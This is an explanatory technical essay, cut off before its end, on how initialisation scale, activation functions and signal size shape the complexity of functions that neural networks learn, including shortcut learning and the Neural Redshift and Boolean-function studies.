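# Initialisation scale and whether neural networks learn a simple shortcut or a complex target

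## What is being scaled, and what counts as a shortcut

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, a program sets the weights to random numbers, and the initialisation scale determines how large those numbers are. Training then adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Engineers usually choose the scale so that training runs smoothly, but it can also influence which function the network learns, because more than one function usually fits the same examples.

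A training set might contain images of handwritten digits, each with a coloured band down one side whose shade also gives the label, from palest for 0 to darkest for 9. Two different functions fit this data. One uses only the shade, and the other uses only the shape of the digit. Both score equally well on the training images and on new images made the same way. Finding out which function a network learned requires images that break the link, such as a 9 with the palest band. An answer near 0 would then indicate that the network uses the shade, and an answer near 9 that it uses the digit. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of this kind in *Neural Redshift* to test whether the size of the signals inside a network affects which function it learns.

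### Shortcuts and simplicity

The shade of the band is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations the model is meant for. The shape of the digit is the core feature, which defines the task and keeps predicting the label when conditions change. Shortcut learning means relying on a spurious feature when the core feature is also available.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new examples from the same source, but fails when the source changes. A rule that works only on the training data is ordinary overfitting. In the paper's toy example, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left of an image, and moons always appear in the other two corners. Shape separates the two classes, but so does location, and so does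 a count of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. Location is the wrong rule only because people wanted a shape recogniser, not because of anything in the data.

This definition also doesn't require a shortcut to be simple. Simplicity bias is a separate idea, the tendency of a network to fit its data with a simple function when complex ones would fit as well. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) use the two terms interchangeably in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, but the distinction is useful. If the spurious feature were the harder one to compute, a bias towards simplicity would steer the network away from it. And where the data contains no spurious feature, the same bias can stop a large network from fitting noise.

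Morwani and colleagues give a formal definition of simplicity bias, which most of this literature lacks. They split each input x into its projection Px onto a few directions, far fewer than the input has, and the remainder P⊥x. A trained network f shows simplicity bias in their sense if f(Px + P⊥x′) ≈ f(x) for any two inputs x and x′, and if a separate network trained on the remainders alone still reaches high accuracy. For the coloured digits, this can be tested by combining the band from one image with the digit from another. The network meets the definition if its output follows the band whatever the digit, and if a second network trained on digits alone does well. Without the requirement on the second network, the definition would also cover networks that merely ignore useless inputs. "Simple" here means that the function depends on few directions of the input, though it can vary in complicated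 ways along them.

### Layers and activation functions

The plainest networks are stacks of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers x and computes

φ(Wx + b)

where W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets known as biases, and φ is the activation function, which acts on each number separately. Without φ the whole stack would collapse into a single linear map. The most common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), φ(u) = max(0, u), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve, nearly straight around zero and flat towards −1 and 1. Some specialised networks use the sine. Random initialisation draws the entries of W, and often b, from a bell curve or a uniform range. Gradient descent then changes them in small steps that reduce the error.

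Multiplying the input of a single ReLU by ten makes its output ten times larger without changing its shape. The same scaling turns the gentle slope of tanh into nearly a step function, and makes a sine oscillate ten times as often over the same range. The size of the incoming signal therefore changes the kind of function that a tanh or sine layer computes.

### Four quantities that papers call "scale"

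Papers on this subject vary at least four different quantities. Teney and colleagues write α for two of them, and George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, write α for a third, so the table gives each quantity its own symbol. In the table, n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of a layer, θ is all the weights and biases, θ₀ is their starting values, and f_θ is the function the network computes.

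| Quantity | Formula | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight scale, s | initial weights uniform between −r and r, with r = s·√(6/(n_in + n_out)) | the size of the initial weights, as a multiple of a common default |
| Weight spread, σ_w | initial weights Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_w | the size of the initial weights, as an absolute number |
| Prefactor, p | each layer computes φ(p(Wx + b)) | the size of every activation function's input, at the start and throughout training |
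| Output scale, α | output = f_θ₀(x) + α(f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)) | how far a given change in the weights moves the output |

The default, s = 1, gives Glorot and Bengio's standard initialisation, which makes the weights smaller in wider layers. For a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, r is about 0.22. In the random networks that Teney and colleagues examine, the biases range from −1 to 1 regardless of s, so a larger s also reduces the biases' relative influence.

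*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) uses the weight spread σ_w for networks that compute yes-or-no functions. Values of σ_w do not translate directly into values of s. In a layer with n inputs and n outputs, s = 1 gives weights with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Theoretical work on random deep networks commonly divides σ_w by √n, in which case s and σ_w coincide. The paper describes its weights without this division, so, taken literally, σ_w = 1 in its layers of width 40 corresponds to s ≈ 6.3. Comparing the direction of a change in scale (larger or smaller) across the two lines of work is therefore safer than comparing particular values.

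Unlike s and σ_w, the prefactor p applies throughout training. Training can shrink large initial weights or grow small ones, but it does not change p. Teney and colleagues favour p because it mimics a rescaling of weights and biases "with no optimization side effects". This is true of the stored weights, which keep their usual size, but the chain rule multiplies the gradients by p at each layer they pass through.

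Unlike s, σ_w and p, the output scale α does not change the function the network computes at the start of training. At that point θ equals θ₀, so the bracket in the formula is zero and α has no effect. Changing α only changes how the network moves away from that starting function.

### Rich and lazy training

That different way of moving has a name. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use "lazy training" for the case where a network behaves, all the way through training, like its own linear approximation at the starting point. The approximation is the first-order Taylor formula:

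f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f_θ₀(x)

Here ∇f_θ₀(x) gives the output's sensitivity to each weight at initialisation. These sensitivities act as a fixed set of features, and training only changes how much each one contributes to the output. In the rich regime, this approximation is no longer accurate, and the network's internal features change substantially to suit the task.

A network with two weights, a and b, and output a·b shows where the difference comes from. Suppose training must raise the output by 3 and moves both weights equally. Starting from a = b = 1, each weight has to double, and the output goes from 1 to 4. The Taylor formula predicts an output of 3, so it misses a third of the change. Starting from a = b = 10, each weight needs to grow by only about 0.15 to take the output from 100 to 103. The formula is then off by about 0.02, so the larger starting weights have made training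 lazy. Multiplying the output by α = 100 has the same effect, and the error starting from a = b = 1 is again about 0.02.

This match holds in any network where multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output by λ^q for some fixed q. Chizat and colleagues show that for such networks, multiplying the initial weights by λ is equivalent to multiplying the output scale by λ^q. The two-weight example has q = 2, so making the initial weights ten times larger is equivalent to making the output scale a hundred times larger. ReLU networks without biases also have this property, with q equal to the number of layers. They reach the lazy regime as the initial weights grow, provided the initial output stays bounded. Networks with tanh or sine activations don't have this property, and networks with biases generally don't either. In these networks, increasing the initial weights and increasing the output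 scale are different interventions, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

The boundary between the rich and lazy regimes can also depend on the network's width. Morwani and colleagues define the regimes by how they initialise a network with one hidden layer of m units. In the rich regime, each unit's output is multiplied by ±1/m before the outputs are summed. In the lazy regime, the multiplier is random and typically about 1/√m in size, which is a hundred times larger when m is 10,000.

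Much of the theory of lazy training uses the tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f_θ(x) · ∇f_θ(x′), which measures the similarity between two examples. When gradient descent takes a small step to correct the output on one example, the output on any other example changes in proportion to the kernel between them. In the lazy regime the kernel barely changes during training, so the random initial weights determine which images count as similar. In the rich regime the kernel can change, and two images with the same band, or two with the same digit, can become more similar during training.

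### Measuring the complexity of a function

The complexity measures that matter most here start by listing a function's outputs over an ordered set of inputs. A yes-or-no function of three bits has eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111, so a string of eight binary digits describes it completely.

Fourier complexity treats such a list as a signal and breaks it into waves. If A_k is the strength of the wave that completes k cycles over the list, the complexity is the average frequency weighted by strength:

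C = (Σ k·A_k) / (Σ A_k)

Lempel–Ziv complexity instead measures how well the list compresses. The algorithm reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that it cannot copy from what came before. Any leftover at the end also counts as a word. For example, 01010101 splits into 0, 1 and 010101, where the last word repeats the earlier pattern. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) applied this word count to functions that networks compute. Mingard and colleagues average the counts for the string read forwards and backwards, then multiply by log₂ of its length. Constant strings are an exception and score log₂ of the length.

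Three strings are enough to show that the two measures disagree. The Fourier column treats the outputs as eight evenly spaced points on a line and uses the waves from k = 1 to 4. A constant string contains none of these waves and scores zero by convention.

| Outputs | The rule on three bits | Fourier complexity | Lempel–Ziv complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000000 | always answer 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 01010101 | copy the last bit | 4 | 9 |
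| 01101000 | answer 1 if exactly one bit is 1 | 2.4 | 13.5 |

Measured by frequency, 01010101 is as complex as an eight-bit string can be, because it flips at every step, but measured by compression it is simpler than 01101000. The frequency measure depends on which inputs count as neighbours. If each string lists a function's outputs for the three-bit inputs 000 to 111, the first function oscillates rapidly along that list, even though it only copies the last input bit. Compression can also overstate complexity. The second function outputs 1 when exactly one input bit is 1, but Lempel–Ziv complexity does not capture that short description. It is only a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string, which no algorithm can compute in general.

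For networks with continuous inputs, Teney and colleagues evaluate the function on a regular grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so they compute Fourier complexity only for networks with two inputs. To compute Lempel–Ziv complexity, they round the outputs to ten levels and take the size of the algorithm's dictionary. When the inputs are whole images, they record the outputs along straight lines between random corners of the input space instead of on a grid. The images along those lines look like static, so the result measures the network's behaviour far from any actual digit.

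"Frequency" can also be misunderstood, and Teney and colleagues warn against confusing the frequencies of a function with those of an image. High frequencies in an image are sharp edges, whereas a function has high frequencies when its output changes often between similar inputs. A function can therefore respond smoothly to images full of sharp edges.

An architecture's preferred complexity at a given scale is the typical complexity of the functions it produces when its weights are drawn at random many times at that scale. Teney and colleagues propose that the complexity of the trained network rises and falls with this preferred complexity, and that a network generalises best when its preferred complexity matches the complexity of the target.

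## Untrained networks: how weight size and activation function set complexity

Researchers can measure an architecture's bias toward functions of a particular complexity without training any networks. Teney and colleagues did this with small networks that take two numbers as input and return one. Because these networks have only two inputs, a program can evaluate each one over its whole input range and display the function as a greyscale picture.

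### Drawing functions at random

The program draws each weight uniformly between −r and r, where r depends on the weight scale s, and each bias uniformly between −1 and 1. In a first layer with two inputs and 64 outputs, r is about 0.3 at s = 1 and about 3 at s = 10. The program then evaluates the network on a 64 × 64 grid over the square [−1, 1]², which gives 4,096 outputs, and repeats the process with new weights. Gaussian and long-tailed distributions gave similar results.

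On this grid, Fourier complexity uses waves with up to 32 cycles in each direction. A second measure replaces the waves with Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of curves of increasing order, and averages the orders in the same way. A tilted plane scores low because it needs only orders 0 and 1, while a surface with many bumps needs high orders. For Lempel–Ziv complexity, the program reads the grid column by column. Reading it in a spiral or a zigzag made very little difference.

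These measures have no common unit, so Teney and colleagues rescale each one to run from 0 to 1. Frequency and compressibility can give different complexity scores for a single function, but across these random networks all the measures were strongly correlated.

The networks had one to six layers. The weight scale ran from 1 to 10 for ReLU and its close relatives, but up to 20 for sine, 30 for Gaussian and 50 for tanh, so the most extreme networks of each type are not directly comparable. But the contrast between ReLU and tanh is already visible in networks with three hidden layers when the scale goes from 1 to 6. Engineers rarely start training with weights this large, but Teney and colleagues point out that the signals inside a trained network can grow large enough to have the same effect.

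### What raises and lowers complexity

Nearly every random ReLU network computed a simple function, whatever its depth or weight scale. ReLU networks can represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights. Random draws almost never produce such weights, though gradient descent can find them.

The other components had the following effects. In the formulas, z is Wx + b, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

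| Component | What it computes | Effect on complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | low at every depth and weight scale tested |
| GELU, Swish, SELU | variants of ReLU | low, rising slightly with depth and weight scale |
| Tanh, Gaussian, sine | tanh(z), exp(−z²/2), sin(z) | rises steeply with depth and weight scale |
| Layer normalisation | φ((z − mean)/standard deviation) | removes the dependence on weight scale |
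| Residual connection | x + φ(x) | lowers it to near the minimum at any depth |
| Multiplicative gating | φ(z) · σ(W′x + b′) | raises it, even with ReLU, and more so with depth and weight scale |
| Width of the layers | | none |
| Size of the biases | | none |

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both taken over all the units of a layer. Doubling every z also doubles the mean and standard deviation, so the factor cancels. Normalisation layers usually then multiply each unit's result by a trainable number, which acts much like the prefactor p. Changing these numbers can shift the complexity without changing the weight matrices.

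A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the activation function. If the input is 10, a tanh can add at most 1 to it, and the sum stays close to a straight line. Gating makes the function more complex because multiplying two waves produces a wave at the sum of their frequencies. The initialisation formula shrinks the weights as layers get wider, which helps explain the lack of a measured effect from width.

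### Why weight scale matters for tanh but not for ReLU

In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by a positive number c only multiplies the output by c^L. This doesn't change any of the three complexity measures, because the Fourier and Chebyshev measures are ratios and the ten Lempel–Ziv levels are scaled to the range of the outputs.

With biases, the scaling factors have to differ between layers. If the first layer's weights and biases grow by c, its output grows by c. If the second layer's weights also grow by c, the weighted input to that layer grows by c², so its biases must grow by c² to stay in proportion. The third layer's biases must grow by c³. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, call such networks quasi-homogeneous, meaning that the output scales uniformly only if different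 parameters scale at different rates.

The random networks in the experiment didn't follow this rule, because their biases stayed between −1 and 1 while s grew. Raising s to 10 therefore changed the shape of the function in the same way as dividing the biases by 10 in the first layer, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. For large s, the shape approaches that of a network with no biases, whose output follows a straight line along every ray from the origin. The functions of ReLU networks should therefore change somewhat as s grows, but they shouldn't keep gaining oscillations, which agrees with the measurements.

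The other activation functions do change shape. For example, a single neuron with weight 1 and bias 0 outputs φ(pu) for an input u between −1 and 1.

| Activation | p | u = 0.1 | u = 0.5 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ReLU | 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Tanh | 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Tanh | 10 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sine | 1 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Sine | 10 | 0.84 | −0.96 | −0.54 |

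The ReLU outputs keep the proportions 1 : 5 : 10. The tanh bends only gently at p = 1, but at p = 10 it rises almost entirely between −0.3 and 0.3 and is nearly flat elsewhere. The sine covers about a third of a period at p = 1 and more than three periods at p = 10. GELU, Swish and SELU fall between ReLU and these two. They bend smoothly near zero but have the shape of a ReLU over a wide enough range, which limits how much larger signals can change them.

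Depth compounds these effects. Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, worked out how fast for infinitely wide random networks whose weights are set to keep the signal's variance the same at every layer. Each layer is then described by a single number k, the factor by which it stretches a small difference between two inputs. If the signals for two inputs have correlation 1 − ε, the correlation is about 1 − kε after one layer and about 1 − k^L·ε after L layers, as long as the difference remains small. If k is below 1, differences die out and the function flattens towards a constant, while if k is above 1, similar inputs end up with unrelated outputs.

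The factor is exactly 1 for ReLU and above 1 for tanh. In simulations with 80 layers, the two lowest frequencies carried 99% of the variance of a random ReLU network, while reaching that share took more than 1,500 frequencies in a tanh network. For a Gaussian activation the factor is p⁴/(1 + 2p²), where p is the prefactor. It is one third at p = 1, crosses 1 at p ≈ 1.55 and reaches about 50 at p = 10. Adding layers therefore makes a Gaussian network simpler when p is below the crossing point and more complex when p is above it. This means that depth does not always raise complexity, at least when the variance is held fixed.

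### A network with no preferred frequency

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards any frequency. It has one hidden layer of sine units with fixed input weights, so each unit produces a wave of one frequency. Training adjusts only the phase and strength of each wave. With random parameters, all frequencies are equally strong on average and the function looks like white noise.

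They then trained this network to reproduce a 64 × 64 photograph from 40% of its pixels, with a pixel's coordinates as input and its brightness as output. It fitted the training pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the others looked essentially random. High-frequency waves can change completely from one pixel to the next, so a pixel's brightness barely constrains its neighbours. This network was also trained by gradient descent, so gradient descent does not produce smooth predictions for every architecture.

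### Untrained GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Like other transformers, it alternates attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, with small two-layer networks that process each position separately.

Teney and colleagues tested whether the same components matter in GPT-2 by giving it fresh random weights and a single random token. The model then generated 100 tokens, always choosing the one with the highest score. They computed the Lempel–Ziv complexity of the list of token numbers, which is higher when the list is harder to compress, and averaged it over 1,000 sequences, each from a new set of weights. They varied the multiplier in layer normalisation rather than the scale of the weights.

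The standard model produced fairly repetitive sequences. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) had already reported this for shorter sequences of two symbols. Untrained GPT-2 models generated sequences built from a short repeating block exponentially more often than irregular ones, and this bias was even stronger in trained models. Teney and colleagues add that the architecture controls the effect. Replacing the usual GELU with ReLU lowered the complexity of the sequences, while SELU, tanh and sine raised it, as did a larger multiplier. More layers magnified the differences. With Gaussian activations, the complexity started low and then climbed above most of the others as the multiplier grew, as the threshold at p ≈ 1.55 would suggest.

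They conclude that transformers inherit their bias from the same building blocks as simpler networks. The ordering of the activation functions fits this conclusion, but repetition in generated text may have a more specific cause. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave an untrained GPT-2-style model 2,000 random token sequences and recorded its prediction for the next token. The most common prediction came up 58.5 times as often as the most common token in a uniform random draw. The paper traces this to activation functions that treat positive and negative inputs differently. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they don't average to zero, which pushes the internal signals for unrelated inputs in a shared direction. Tanh is symmetric and has no such effect. In a simplified model, one ReLU block gave unrelated inputs an average cosine similarity of 0.31, and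 a second block raised it to 0.49. Replacing the second block with averaging over positions, as untrained attention roughly does, raised it from 0.31 to 0.98.

A model whose signals all point the same way will keep choosing the same token, whether the function it computes is smooth or jagged. This could explain why ReLU gave the most repetitive sequences and tanh more varied ones, but not why a larger multiplier increased complexity. The effect also varies a lot between transformers. In Li and colleagues' tests, the most frequently predicted token made up 2.6% to 6.75% of predictions for a small GPT-2, but less than 0.1% for a model of the same size with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2.

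### From random networks to trained ones

Teney and colleagues call their hypothesis the Neural Redshift, after the shift of light towards lower frequencies. They state it as three propositions, in which F is the target function, f̄ is a network with random weights, f* is the same architecture after training, and C is a measure of complexity.

1. Each architecture has a bias towards functions of a particular complexity c.
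2. Random weights reveal it: C(f̄) = c with very high probability. Training preserves the ordering: C(f*) = g(c) for some monotonic function g.
3. The architecture whose trained complexity is closer to the target's generalises better. If |C(F) − g(c₁)| < |C(F) − g(c₂)|, then the first of the two trained networks performs better than the second.

For tanh, Gaussian and sine networks, "architecture" has to include the weight scale or prefactor, because c changes with it. The random-network experiments support the first proposition and the first half of the second, while the rest is about training.

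The function g is unknown, so the second proposition predicts only the direction of a change. g must also depend on the training data, since a ReLU network trained on a complex pattern can become complex. The third proposition is too strong if taken literally, because matching the target's complexity does not guarantee a good fit. For example, a checkerboard and its negative have the same complexity but disagree at every point. Teney and colleagues accept that a match is helpful but not sufficient, partly because some activation functions failed on their modular-sum tasks at every prefactor. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues later found tasks where activation functions biased towards higher complexity beat ReLU, though on images the best ones they found were nearly identical to ReLU and GELU.

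Some evidence suggests that random networks can help predict which functions trained networks learn. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares two probabilities for each function that fits a training set. The first is the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, ends at that function. The second is the probability that a network with random weights computes that function, given that the network fits the training data. The two correlate closely, but the second is estimated with an approximation that assumes infinitely wide networks.

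In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a related result for ReLU networks of finite width. They consider a network of width W and depth D, drawn uniformly from all weight settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d reproduces the target, the large network's error rate on new inputs is at most of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds because so many of the large network's weight settings imitate the small network that they dominate the random draw. It depends only logarithmically on the range allowed for the weights. However, the theorem covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data, so when a shortcut and the core feature both predict every label there, it doesn't determine which one the network will use.

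Training can also make weight scale matter when it doesn't in random networks. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, trained small ReLU image classifiers on 16 handwritten 0s and 7s. They compared these with random networks that happened to classify the same 16 digits correctly. Changing the weight scale made no difference to the random networks, as expected from the scaling argument. With initial weights between −1 and 1, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new digits, against 82.8% for the random networks. With smaller, standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%, a difference that could not have been predicted from the untrained functions. Large weights produce large outputs, so the training error becomes tiny as soon as all the labels are right, and the updates nearly stop.

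The same gap appears in larger networks. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), Das, Beneventano and colleagues trained a nine-layer residual network on small photographs. The network used batch normalisation, which also cancels the size of the weights in the layer before it, so the initial scale should have had little effect on the untrained function. Yet with SGD at a low learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest initial scale to 58.6% at the largest, although the network fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale. With a well-tuned version of SGD, the difference disappeared.

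## Targets of known complexity with no shortcut present

The Neural Redshift hypothesis predicts that a network makes fewer mistakes on new data when its preferred complexity is closer to the target's. Two sets of experiments tested this on artificial tasks that had no spurious feature and a target function whose complexity the researchers controlled. In one set, larger signals helped networks learn complex targets, but in the other, larger weights made networks worse on simple targets and gave no clear benefit on complex ones.

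### Learning seven-bit functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 preprint, Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained networks to compute Boolean (yes-or-no) functions of seven bits. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The networks had ten layers of 40 tanh units, enough to represent all of them.

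For each target, the researchers trained 1,000 networks from different random starting weights. Each network was trained on 64 randomly chosen inputs until it got all of them right, then tested on the other 64. The training examples alone don't determine any of the test outputs, so 2^64 different functions fit the training examples perfectly. A function picked at random from these would get half the test inputs wrong on average.

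The weight spread σ_w ranged from 1 to 8. According to the article's *Supplementary Information*, σ_w is divided by the square root of the layer's width, so it matches the weight scale s in the hidden layers. σ_w = 1 is therefore the common default, and σ_w = 8 is eight times the default. The preprint's wording wrongly implied that σ_w = 1 was about six times the default.

### Order and chaos in tanh networks

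Tanh networks without biases switch from an ordered to a chaotic regime at σ_w = 1. Close to zero, tanh(z) is almost equal to z, so each layer multiplies the typical size of a small signal by about σ_w. In the ordered regime, where σ_w is below 1, signals shrink from layer to layer, and so do the differences between the signals for different inputs. In the chaotic regime, where σ_w is above 1, small signals grow until the flat parts of the tanh curve limit them, and small differences between inputs grow too. The trained networks had no biases at the start, so those with σ_w = 1 began exactly on the border between the two regimes.

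Mingard and colleagues show that in the chaotic regime, as the depth and σ_w of an infinitely wide network both go to infinity, all Boolean functions become equally likely and the bias towards simplicity vanishes. How quickly the bias fades as depth and σ_w increase is an open question.

Large initial weights can greatly raise the complexity these tanh networks prefer, but reducing σ_w below the default doesn't lower it. At σ_w = 0.5 or 0.1, the units act almost linearly, the bias towards simple functions is slightly weaker than at σ_w = 1, and test errors barely change.

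### How a bias can cancel the growth in the number of functions

The prior P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. The researchers estimated it from 100 million random networks. At σ_w = 1, the estimates are close to Zipf's law, with the r-th most common function having a probability of about 1/(89r). The most common function would appear in about one network in 89, and the thousandth in about one in 89,000. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 3 × 10^-39.

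At σ_w = 1 the probability of a function falls roughly as 2^(-K), where K is its Lempel–Ziv complexity. Each extra unit of complexity halves it. But complex functions are far more numerous. A function of complexity K has a description about K bits long, and there are 2^K bit strings of that length, so the number of functions roughly doubles with each unit. The probability that a random network computes some function of complexity K is the product of the two:

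P(K) ≈ 2^K × 2^(-K) = constant

The measured P(K) is nearly flat at σ_w = 1. A random network initialised this way is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity, even though almost all functions are complex.

This balance is sensitive to how fast a function's probability falls with complexity. If it falls as 2^(-αK) with α slightly below 1, P(K) grows as 2^((1-α)K). With α = 0.9, a complexity of 130 is about a thousand times as likely as a complexity of 30, and with α = 0.8 about a million times. A strong bias towards simplicity remains at σ_w = 8, where Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the average is so small that each of the simplest functions would turn up only about once in 30 trillion random networks, and nearly all random networks compute something complex.

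The effect of σ_w persists after training. At σ_w = 1, the function that networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while at σ_w = 8 the learned functions were typically more complex than the target. In one test with 100 training examples and 10,000 sampled solutions, no solution had a complexity above about 70 at σ_w = 1, and none had a complexity below about 70 at σ_w = 8. Both kinds of network fitted their training data perfectly, so the σ_w = 8 networks were overfitting in the classic sense, by learning some of the many complex functions that match the target on the training examples but on little else.

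### Test error and target complexity

On simple targets, networks with σ_w = 8 made significantly more test errors than those with σ_w = 1. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on the most complex targets both did poorly. The learner that picked at random among the fitting functions stayed at 50% error throughout. On the most complex targets, a theoretical upper limit on the error is slightly lower for σ_w = 8, because networks with that setting give those targets more prior probability. In the trained networks, though, this advantage was too small to be useful.

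The researchers generated each target by placing a chosen number of 1s at random positions in the string of 128 outputs, so the simplest targets give the same answer for almost every input. A network that always gave the majority answer would do well on them. But networks with σ_w = 1 also learned some evenly balanced functions from 100 training examples, so they can do more than find the majority answer.

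Large initial weights might also harm training in ways unrelated to the prior. ReLU networks provide a control, because their prior barely changes with σ_w. When the researchers trained them with cross-entropy, an error measure that keeps falling as correct answers become more confident, σ_w had little effect on test error, which supports the prior as the explanation for the tanh results. With squared error, which pulls outputs towards exactly +1 or −1, large weights made ReLU networks generalise worse too. The prior cannot explain this, and Mingard and colleagues attribute it to solutions that separate the two classes by only a small margin.

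In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that nobody uses a network with ten layers of width 40 on seven-bit inputs. The researchers replied that such a network can represent all 2^128 functions of those inputs and overfits easily, which is the problem they wanted to study. They added that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar results.

They also trained tanh networks of width 200 on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs. Test error again rose with σ_w and with depth. They measured complexity by the share of images for which a slight change can alter the network's answer. This share was much higher for untrained networks with σ_w = 2 than for those with σ_w = 1. When they made the digit task more complex by giving 25% or 50% of the training images random labels, the difference between small and large σ_w shrank, as it had for complex Boolean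 targets.

### Predicting the result without training

If training picked functions in proportion to their prior probability, Bayes' rule would predict the outcome. Let P(S) be the probability that a random network fits the training set S. Then, for any function that fits S,

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

and functions that don't fit have probability zero. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For 10% errors and 64 examples this is about 0.001, so the data rule out most functions that are far from the target. Grouping functions by complexity gives

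P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε_K)^m

The researchers calculated the second factor by averaging (1 − ε)^m over the five functions of complexity K with the fewest errors. That factor depends only on the target and the amount of data, while P(K) depends only on the architecture and its initial weights, so neither requires a trained network.

They compared this prediction with the complexities of the functions that trained networks computed, for three targets and several training set sizes. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average divergence between the predicted and trained distributions was 0.27 at σ_w = 1 and 0.28 at σ_w = 8, compared with 2.26 between the trained networks at the two settings. The prior therefore accounts for most of the effect of σ_w on the complexity of the learned function.

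The agreement between prediction and training is not exact. A referee asked for a statistical test showing no significant difference, but the tests in the supplement found different average complexities in all but two cases. The calculation also uses the target to work out the errors, so it explains which functions training selects but can't forecast performance on an unknown task.

### Modular sums

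Teney and colleagues chose a task that is difficult for standard networks. Each input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The label is 1 if the sum of the numbers leaves a remainder of at most M/2 when divided by M, and 0 otherwise. For M = 10, remainders from 0 to 5 give 1 and remainders from 6 to 9 give 0.

The label alternates with period M as one of the numbers increases. The researchers used M = 10, 7 and 4, which give about 1.6, 2.3 and 4 cycles over the 16 possible values of a single number. A smaller M therefore means a higher-frequency target, though the rule can be stated in the same few words.

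The networks had four layers of width 128 and were trained for 3,000 steps, with five random seeds per setting. The experiments varied the prefactor p instead of the initial weights. ReLU networks solved only the M = 10 version. They could fit the training data perfectly for M = 7 and M = 4, but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the prefactor was right.

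With Gaussian activations, the best prefactor p rose with the target's frequency. The researchers fitted a parabola to accuracy as a function of p for each task, and its peak moved towards larger p as M fell from 10 to 7 to 4. A parabola always has a single peak, so the exact optimum is uncertain, but the three peaks fall in the order the hypothesis predicts. Their heights are harder to compare. Taken literally, the labelling rule gives 1 for three of the four remainders when M = 4, so a constant answer would be right about 75% of the time, compared with about 60% when M = 10.

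The prefactor p should rise with the target's frequency, as a single sine unit shows. If the unit gives every number in the list the same weight w, it computes sin(p(w·sum + b)), which repeats each time the sum grows by 2π/(pw). To repeat with period M, it needs pw = 2π/M, which is 0.63 for M = 10, 0.90 for M = 7 and 1.57 for M = 4. If training leaves w at about the same size for each M, the best p for M = 4 is 2.5 times the best p for M = 10. A Gaussian unit produces one bump instead of a repeating wave, but a larger p makes the bump narrower, so a layer of these units can build a higher-frequency wave.

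### Two meanings of "complex"

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes the two studies as reinforcing each other. Their results on untrained networks do, but their results on complex targets seem to conflict. Larger prefactors helped with high-frequency modular sums, while larger weights hardly helped with complex Boolean functions.

Part of the answer is that the Boolean study's complex targets have no pattern to find. The program placed their 1s at random, so the 64 training outputs carry almost no information about the other 64. A network with σ_w = 8 tends to learn a function of high complexity, like the target, but there are an enormous number of such functions. No other learning method could do better in general, because every method's test error averages 50% over all 2^128 targets, a result known as a no-free-lunch theorem.

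A modular sum has high frequency but a short description. Once a network can produce waves of the right frequency, a limited number of examples can fix their direction and phase. The larger prefactor helps because it makes a regular but fast-changing function easier to learn, not because it favours complex functions in general.

The Boolean study can be used to check this explanation because it includes functions closely related to modular sums. Mingard and colleagues trained networks with σ_w = 1 on 16 of the 32 possible five-bit inputs. The table gives the Lempel–Ziv complexity of three of their targets and the number of bits that can each change the answer when flipped. This number is the Boolean counterpart of frequency.

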